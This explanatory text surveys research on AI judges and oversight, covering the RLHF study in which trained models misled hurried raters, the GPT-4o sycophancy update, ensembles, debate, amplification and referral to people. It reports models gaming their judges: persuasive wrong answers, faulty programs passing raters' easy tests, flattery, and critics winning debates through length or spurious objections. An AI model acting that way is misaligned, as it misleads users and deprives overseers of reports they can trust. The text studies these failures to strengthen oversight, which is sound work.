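When the judge is a person in a hurry, training may produce outputs that mislead people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program. The story task used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

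| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly any more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first column, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes allowed on the stories, but a typical story would take about 15 minutes to read.

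In the programming task, the proxy matched raters closely but was still easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually tested a program on a few simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the raters tried. The programs were also harder to read, which made raters more dependent on those tests.

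Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training, which now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

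Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely better than chance, so access to the full story made a large difference.

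They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Their criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, not whether raters approved the wrong answers. The original study is therefore good evidence that outputs optimised for persuasiveness can mislead hurried people, but weak evidence that standard training usually produces such outputs. It is most relevant where the judge lacks the evidence needed to recognise a good answer, as when viewers rate a lecture without seeing its sources.

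### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has caused problems in real products. In the best-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

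The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that separates their effects.

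Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on evidence similar to that used in the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in such a trial by flattering them. The experts' impressions were less precise but less dependent on what the training had optimised. None of the standard tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it.

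In the same first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person who enjoys having an impulsive plan praised may feel differently after acting on it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

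### Limiting how far the model can drift

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. This should help if the judge is reliable on ordinary outputs and unreliable on strange ones. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they thought the result might depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and none prevented overoptimisation.

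Targeting a single known weakness may not be enough either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length changed the relationship between drift and quality but didn't reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. The judge's score can't show when that is, so careful people would have to check outputs at several points during training. With 200 checks at each of ten points, the checking would take about 330 hours if each check took ten minutes, and 10,000 hours if each took five hours.

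### Using several judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. In the best-of-100 example, replacing one judge with four changes the winner's average true value as follows:

| Share of the error variance common to all judges | One judge | Average of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When half of the error variance is shared, even an unlimited number of judges would raise the figure only to 2.05. Reward models combined in this way "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite. The outputs found by Liu and colleagues fooled a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which come from three different model families, so judges from different developers can still share weaknesses.

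An average can also fail when only one judge is wrong, if the error is large enough. Suppose four judges give a faulty output 20, 1, 1 and 1, and give a good output 3, 4, 3 and 4. The faulty output has the higher average, 5.75 compared with 3.5. A *penalty for uncertainty* takes the judges' disagreement into account, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
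|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 20, 1, 1, 1 | 5.75 | 8.2 | −2.5 |
| Good output | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Now the good output wins. This kind of caution has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) that optimising an ordinary reward model can fail where optimising a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the training data cover the relevant outputs well enough.

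The penalty for disagreement does nothing about a fault that all the judges share, because they will agree on the wrong score. It can also lower the scores of good outputs, such as an original argument or a lecture that suits only some viewers, because judges may disagree about them. A model trained with a strong penalty might therefore learn to write things that nobody objects to.

Mechanical checks can catch some failures that every LLM judge would miss. In Wahi's later system, no model can approve a change that a fixed rule has rejected, and the agents can't read the files containing the answers. The tests also include cases that no system could pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Such rules can detect a missing rubric, but they can't measure the quality of an argument.

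### Collecting fresh labels during training

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about the outputs that the model is producing now. The developer stops training from time to time, collects labels for the new outputs and retrains the judge on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides the training into *k* equal stages and updates the reward model before each one, the gold score at the end should rise by

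β × *d* × ln *k*

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again for illustration, optimising against a single reward model would raise the gold score to a peak of about 1.4 when *d* is 2.7. Updating the reward model once, halfway through, would raise the score at that distance to about 2.3. This extrapolation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each stage add up. Taken literally, it also implies that adding updates would raise the peak without limit, so it must fail at some point. Updating the reward model also wouldn't reduce the regressional effect, because each new model has its own random errors.

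Some developers already retrain judges in this way. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate websites and apps, describes one called WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's latest attempts so that the model learns from the behaviour it has to assess. The survey still lists keeping judges reliable under prolonged optimisation as an open problem.

New labels help only if the labellers can recognise what has gone wrong. A few careful readers would have rejected the refusals that Liu and colleagues found, and retraining the judge on those verdicts might have removed the incentive to refuse. But in Wen and colleagues' story task, raters given three minutes approved up to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. A reward model retrained on their verdicts would learn to reward the same persuasive mistakes.

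## Longer reasoning, debate and referral to people

Developers can also try to improve a judge's verdicts without retraining it on new labels. They can give the judge more time or evidence, let another model argue with it, break the question into pieces, or pass the hardest cases to a person who can spend five hours on them.

### More time to reason

Many language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how three small Qwen3 models performed as judges with this mode on and off. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. It was useful when the judge had something to verify, such as an intermediate step in a proof, but did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations.

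Even in maths, a judge may have little to work out if it already has the right answer to compare with. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of 16 small models as judges, cutting the reasoning to a minimum made judging maths answers nearly 800 times cheaper and usually slightly more accurate.

Results for open-ended questions are mixed, partly because researchers measure success differently. *SLMJury* also compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 as judges of chatbot answers. Scores from the version that always reasons had a rank correlation of 0.57 with reference scores from another language model, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary version. But when the reference was people's ratings of summaries, the ordinary version did better.

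*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models against people's preferences between pieces of creative writing, chosen so that neither had an obvious fault. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while reward models trained to reason before scoring picked it 81.8% of the time. The two groups differed in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, and general-purpose reasoning models did no better than models trained for the task. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, reasoning helped small models on every kind of question. It made one larger model better at judging checkable answers but slightly worse at judging open-ended ones. Reasoning barely helped the 2025 models that rated philosophical critiques.

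Reasoning takes a lot of compute when a judge has to score millions of outputs. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run their reasoning judge as to train the model it was scoring.

### Tools and sources

More thinking can't supply a fact that the judge never had. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges a tool that splits an answer into separate factual claims, searches the web for each one and reports whether the results support it. They tested it on pairs of long answers, one of which contained factual errors that they had inserted:

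| | Correct choices without the tool | Correct choices with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked simply for the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |

Three human annotators chose correctly 77% of the time on average, excluding ties. A crude judge did better than these annotators when it had the search tool, but detailed instructions, which included telling the judge to write its own answer first, produced most of the same gain without searching. Findeis and colleagues also gave judges tools for running code and checking arithmetic, and found that tools helped in many cases but not all.

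*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that use tools to gather their own evidence. It collected scores for five such judges and three that only reason, all of them small models. On one benchmark the best tool-using judge scored 83.7%, ten points above the best reasoning-only judge, but on JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, one point below the best reasoning-only judge. Both benchmarks give every judge the same fixed pairs of answers, so they may understate the value of searching for evidence that the pairs don't contain.

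Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the value of that evidence. In one example, someone asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it identified one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

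The researchers, at a company called Hosho, then asked three judges whether 1,100 claims were supported by their source documents. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored far lower than the cheapest did with them. A site that wants to catch badly sourced lectures should therefore pay to get the sources to the judge before it pays for a better judge.

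Extra material can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues had one judge look for factual errors in news summaries, and varied what it saw alongside each summary:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A good summary written by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
| The original article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the person's summary | 0.618 | 70% |

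The person's summary was accurate, but it was only one of many acceptable ones. The judge seems to have treated anything missing from the person's summary as an error, even when it could check the article. On questions with a single right answer, giving the judge that answer raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Showing a reference answer to a judge of essays or lectures is therefore risky, because essays and lectures can be good in many ways.

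In a test on retrieved passages, the judge found nearly as many errors when it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as when it saw everything (90.8% compared with 92.7%). Asking a judge to restate the source before giving a verdict reduced its accuracy on long documents from 70.0% to 66.5%. Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the standard they had set. The benefit of seeing the source is much better established than their theory of why it helps.

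### Two models arguing in front of a judge

A judge with all the evidence may still not know where to look. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a remedy. Two AI systems take turns defending different answers to a question, and a person or weaker model decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

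*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, explains the procedure with a debate about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. You can choose Bali without having researched either place. If each speaker had three possible points to make at each of six turns, there would be 3⁶, or 729, possible debates, and you would have read only one. But a skilled opponent of Bali would have chosen the most damaging line of attack, so if that one failed, the other 728 would probably have failed too.

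In a debate about the lecture, one model might generate a claim that the lecture is reliable, and the other a claim that it misquotes a source twelve minutes in. The judge then has to check only one quotation, which takes minutes instead of hours.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. Human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

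In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known facts about science and technology. Their judges chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

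| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

People were right 58% of the time after a debate and 49% after a consultancy, so debate only took them from below the level of random guessing to slightly above it. The groups had about 90 and 80 people, so this difference could also be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't help. Among the model judges, chance could explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 but not the fall for Gemma.

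A debater can also sway people by exploiting a known weakness in human reasoning. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used this tactic in 119 of 188 cases. Judges who noticed the tactic and mentioned it sided with that debater just as often as the others. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies did so in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to be sure that the habit helps.

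### When an opponent helps

A critic is useful to a judge only if it has information the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither debater had to defend an assigned position.

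Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The score was the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to prove a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could easily test whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.

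Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. When verdicts serve as rewards, approving wrong solutions trains bad habits into a model. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference, so a developer who only wants better verdicts can skip them.

Training is a harder test, because the debaters learn what works on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The same model played two roles, writing solutions and criticising them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went in its favour, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers kept the answer key for measuring the results:

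| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (77.3%). This gain is modest, and the critic's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is especially useful to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

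This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention a concurrent study in which the solutions became more accurate but critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Long arguments are sometimes necessary, though, and a 150-word limit would rule out many good philosophical objections.

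### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can argue for a false conclusion without saying anything that an opponent can easily refute. Suppose a 200-step argument for a false conclusion contains one subtle mistake. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but has time to examine only ten steps closely, so the chance of finding the mistake is 5%. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

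The judge has no good policy here. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can find a mistake, a dishonest debater will usually win. If the judge rejects any argument that the opponent says must be wrong somewhere, an honest debater with a long, correct argument will lose. A stronger opponent helps only if the ability to find mistakes improves faster than the ability to hide them.

Elasky and colleagues cite a proposed solution called *prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to find the faulty one. In the 200-step argument, an opponent who is 99% sure of every step can still reasonably doubt the conclusion, because 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 13% if the steps are independent. The results for this method are theoretical, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test it.

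### Debates with no correct answer

Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues all used questions with known answers, so they could tell whether a judge who changed sides had moved towards the truth. Nobody can check this when the question is whether a punishment was fair.

Debate can still help with the factual parts of such a question by exposing a misquoted source or a forgotten consequence. It may also reveal what the judge cares about. In the holiday example, one debater supports Bali by pointing out that "You prefer too hot to too cold", which is a good argument because it is your holiday. Appealing to the judge's preferences would be a bad way to settle a criminal sentence. A debater who learns that a judge dislikes long sentences can use that to win, and the verdict will then be further from what other people would conclude after careful thought.

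Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider may become less biased, because an honest debater will point the bias out, but a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it. They suspect that debate improves judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse, though they call this only an intuition.

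A developer needs another standard to find out which is happening on a value-laden question. One option is to have several people spend five hours reaching their verdicts without hearing a debate, then check whether a quick judge moves towards those verdicts after hearing one. Another is to rerun the debate with the two systems swapping sides. If the same system wins from both sides, the judge is responding to its skill rather than the merits of the answer. Neither test can show that the verdict is right, and a fair-minded judge could still be misled by something both debaters left out.

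### Building up judgement in rounds

Debate gives the judge an opponent's help. Christiano also proposed giving a person many assistants and then training a model to copy the result, a procedure called *iterated distillation and amplification* that Ajeya Cotra later explained for a wider audience. It works in a cycle:

1. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, has a model answer them, and combines the answers into a verdict. This is *amplification*, because the person reaches a better verdict than they could alone in the same time.
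2. Developers train a fast model to predict the person's assisted verdicts. This is *distillation*.
3. The person uses the new model as the assistant for harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

In the lecture example, a checker might ask the model twenty questions of the form "Does this source support this claim?" and reach a verdict in half an hour instead of five hours. The distilled model would then produce such verdicts in seconds, and in the next round a checker could use it to assess a thesis that relies on twenty lectures. Ought saw its work on predicting slow judgements as practice for this process. In the first round, the assistant adds little, so distillation is nearly the same task as predicting what a person would conclude after thinking for longer.

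Mistakes in one round become part of the training data for the next. Suppose each distillation adds new errors in 2% of verdicts, and a share of the assistant's old errors also gets through to the final verdict. If each verdict uses *m* answers from the assistant, and a wrong answer has a chance *s* of spoiling the verdict, then as long as errors are rare

new error rate ≈ 2% + *m* × *s* × old error rate

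Everything depends on whether *m* × *s* is above or below 1:

| Rounds | *m* × *s* = 0.5 | *m* × *s* = 1 | *m* × *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26% |

With twenty questions per verdict, errors stay under control only if fewer than one in twenty wrong answers spoils the verdict. That is plausible when the pieces overlap, because a mistake about one source stands out against the other nineteen, but not for a proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. The formula also treats errors as independent. If every model in the chain overrates confident speakers, the person will receive twenty answers biased in the same direction and see no conflict between them.

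You and colleagues describe a small-scale version of this problem in judges that work in stages, where a flawed rubric or a wrongly extracted fact limits every later step. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how feedback can build up errors over several rounds. A model revised its answers in response to a judge's comments, and a program then counted how many of the original instructions the answers followed:

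| Instructions followed | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge saw only the answers | 85% | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| Judge also saw the instructions | 85% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The judge without the instructions kept flagging things that were already right, and the model kept changing them. Nobody trained a new model between rounds, so this isn't a test of distillation. But it suggests that repetition can make verdicts better or worse, depending on what the person or model judging can see.

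Developers can protect the cycle by having people judge a few questions in each round at full length, without the assistant. This gets harder as the rounds go on, because later rounds are meant to answer questions that nobody could settle unaided. Some questions may also be hard to divide into parts. Raters of philosophical critiques, for example, adjust the product of centrality and strength to reach an overall score, so those two ratings don't capture all of their judgement.

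### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer who can't make the judge reliable on every case can have it decide only those on which it is confident and refer the rest to people. Suppose a model is confident about 80% of lectures and agrees with a five-hour review on 95% of those. Reviewers decide the other 20%:

agreement = 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 100% = 96%

expert time = 0.20 × 5 hours = 1 hour per lecture on average

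Suppose also that the model would have been right about 70% of the lectures it refers. The alternatives then compare as follows:

| | Agreement with a five-hour review | Expert hours per lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 90% | 0 |
| Experts review a random 20% | 92% | 1 |
| Experts review the 20% on which the model is least confident | 96% | 1 |
| Experts review everything | 100% | 5 |

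Using the model's confidence to choose which cases experts review removes three times as many errors as choosing them at random, for the same expert time. People also don't have to spot broken-leg cases themselves, but the scheme's main weakness is that it relies on the model to identify unusual cases.

The model made all the remaining errors with confidence, so no expert will look at them. Suppose lecturers learn what the model approves, and one lecture in ten is now a polished fake that it confidently passes, while the rest are as before. Out of 1,000 lectures, the model gets all 100 fakes and 36 ordinary lectures wrong, so agreement falls from 96% to 86%. The model now refers only 180 lectures, and expert time falls to 0.9 hours per lecture, so a manager who watched only the workload would think the system had improved.

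Confident errors of this kind are common in some checkers. Kumar and colleagues tested a small model that estimates whether a source supports a claim. The median score was 0.986 out of 1 for claims that contained an invented fact and 0.995 for error-free claims. Any threshold low enough to accept most error-free claims would also accept about half of those with an invented fact.

People's confidence can also be a weak guide to whether they are right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time. The most confident 28% of their verdicts were right 75% of the time, and the rest about 56% of the time. If experts took over all the less confident cases, accuracy would rise to 93%, but they would have to review 72% of the cases, at an average of 3.6 expert hours per case. Referral saves much more expert time when the judge is already accurate and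 is less confident in the cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Setting the threshold

The best-known method for deciding when a judge is confident enough comes from *Trust or Escalate*, a paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi presented at ICLR in 2025. The developer chooses a target, such as 80% agreement with people, and collects human verdicts on a sample of cases. The developer then starts with a high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping when the sample no longer supports the target with high statistical confidence. The judge's confidence is measured by prompting the model to imitate several annotators and checking how far the imitations agree. A cheap model judges each case first and passes uncertain cases to stronger models.

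On part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee is of agreement with visitors' votes, which are quick judgements. A similar guarantee for careful judgement would take many more hours. To be 95% sure that at least 95% of confident verdicts match a five-hour review, a developer would have to check 59 of them and find no mismatch, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. These checks would take 295 hours. With one mismatch, the developer would need 93 checks in total, or 465 hours.

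The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the sample, which the polished fakes don't. Zhang and colleagues tried to prepare for such changes in a system that decides when a judge should use its expensive reasoning mode. The system learns from past cases to get as many verdicts right as it can within a fixed budget. To make it robust, they trained it on a deliberately pessimistic mixture, in which each case has a weight proportional to

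e^((average accuracy − accuracy on this case)/τ)

A smaller τ makes the mixture more pessimistic. With τ at 0.5, a case the system gets wrong counts about 7.4 times as much as one it gets right. In the experiments, this gave better accuracy for the money when the mixture of cases changed. But the method can only reweight cases in its training data, so it can't give more weight to polished fakes if the data contain none.

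Agreement between several judges doesn't solve the problem either because, as You and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how likely they are to be right. Random checks of confident verdicts are cruder but catch more. Sixty such checks would have found about three errors before the fakes appeared and would find about ten afterwards, which is enough to alert the developer. The checks take 300 hours for every 1,000 lectures, but a developer who skips them won't learn that the 95% figure is out of date.

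### Who decides the referred cases

The worked example counts every expert review as correct because it uses that review as the standard. If a second reviewer would agree with the first on only 85% of the referred lectures, the system would match the second reviewer about 93% of the time (0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 85%). The true figure could be lower, since a model trained on people's verdicts will tend to be least confident where people disagree. Referral therefore tends to send experts the cases on which a single expert's verdict is least reliable. Using three reviewers would triple the expert time to three hours per referred lecture.

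A model can also be confident about a value-laden question because it is certain of the majority view, even though many people disagree. If 70% of people would approve of an act after careful thought, a prediction of approval is still wrong about the other 30%. A referral rule should therefore depend on both how certain the model is of the majority view and how many people it predicts will disagree. Extra reviewers can explain what the disagreement is about, so that somebody with the authority to choose can take it into account.

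Irving and Askell suggest that when a system recognises such a disagreement, it should look for an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is usually safe if the question is whether to recommend a lecture. But a court that waits leaves someone in prison or a victim without a remedy, so whether to wait is itself a decision that somebody has to judge.
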